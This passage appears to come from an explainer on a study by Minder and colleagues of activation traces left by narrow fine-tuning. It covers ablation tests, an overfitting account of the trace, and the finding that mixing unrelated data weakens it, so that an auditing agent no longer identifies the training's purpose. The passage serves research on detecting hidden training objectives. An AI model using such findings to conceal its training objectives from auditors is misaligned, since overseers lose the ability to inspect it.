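The researchers also tested whether the models use the trace. In three models, they replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, so the trace had been helping. On ordinary text, removing the trace improved predictions in two of the three models. Minder and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all share a theme, so the model lowers its loss by representing that theme all the time.

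Ordinary chat training left little or no trace that this method could detect. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also weakened the trace, even when there was only a tenth as much unrelated text as narrow data. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer identify the training's purpose in any setting. With the mixed data, the models sometimes learned the intended facts less well, especially the Llama model. Results from narrowly trained test models may therefore exaggerate how visible a training-only objective would be in a product trained on varied data.

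In all of these models, the narrow training came last, so the experiments don't measure how long the trace would survive further training. But if removing the trace improves a model's predictions of web text, as in the result on ordinary text, further training on web text should tend to remove it, even though that text has nothing to do with baking or finance. How much of the trace remained would then depend on how long that training continued.
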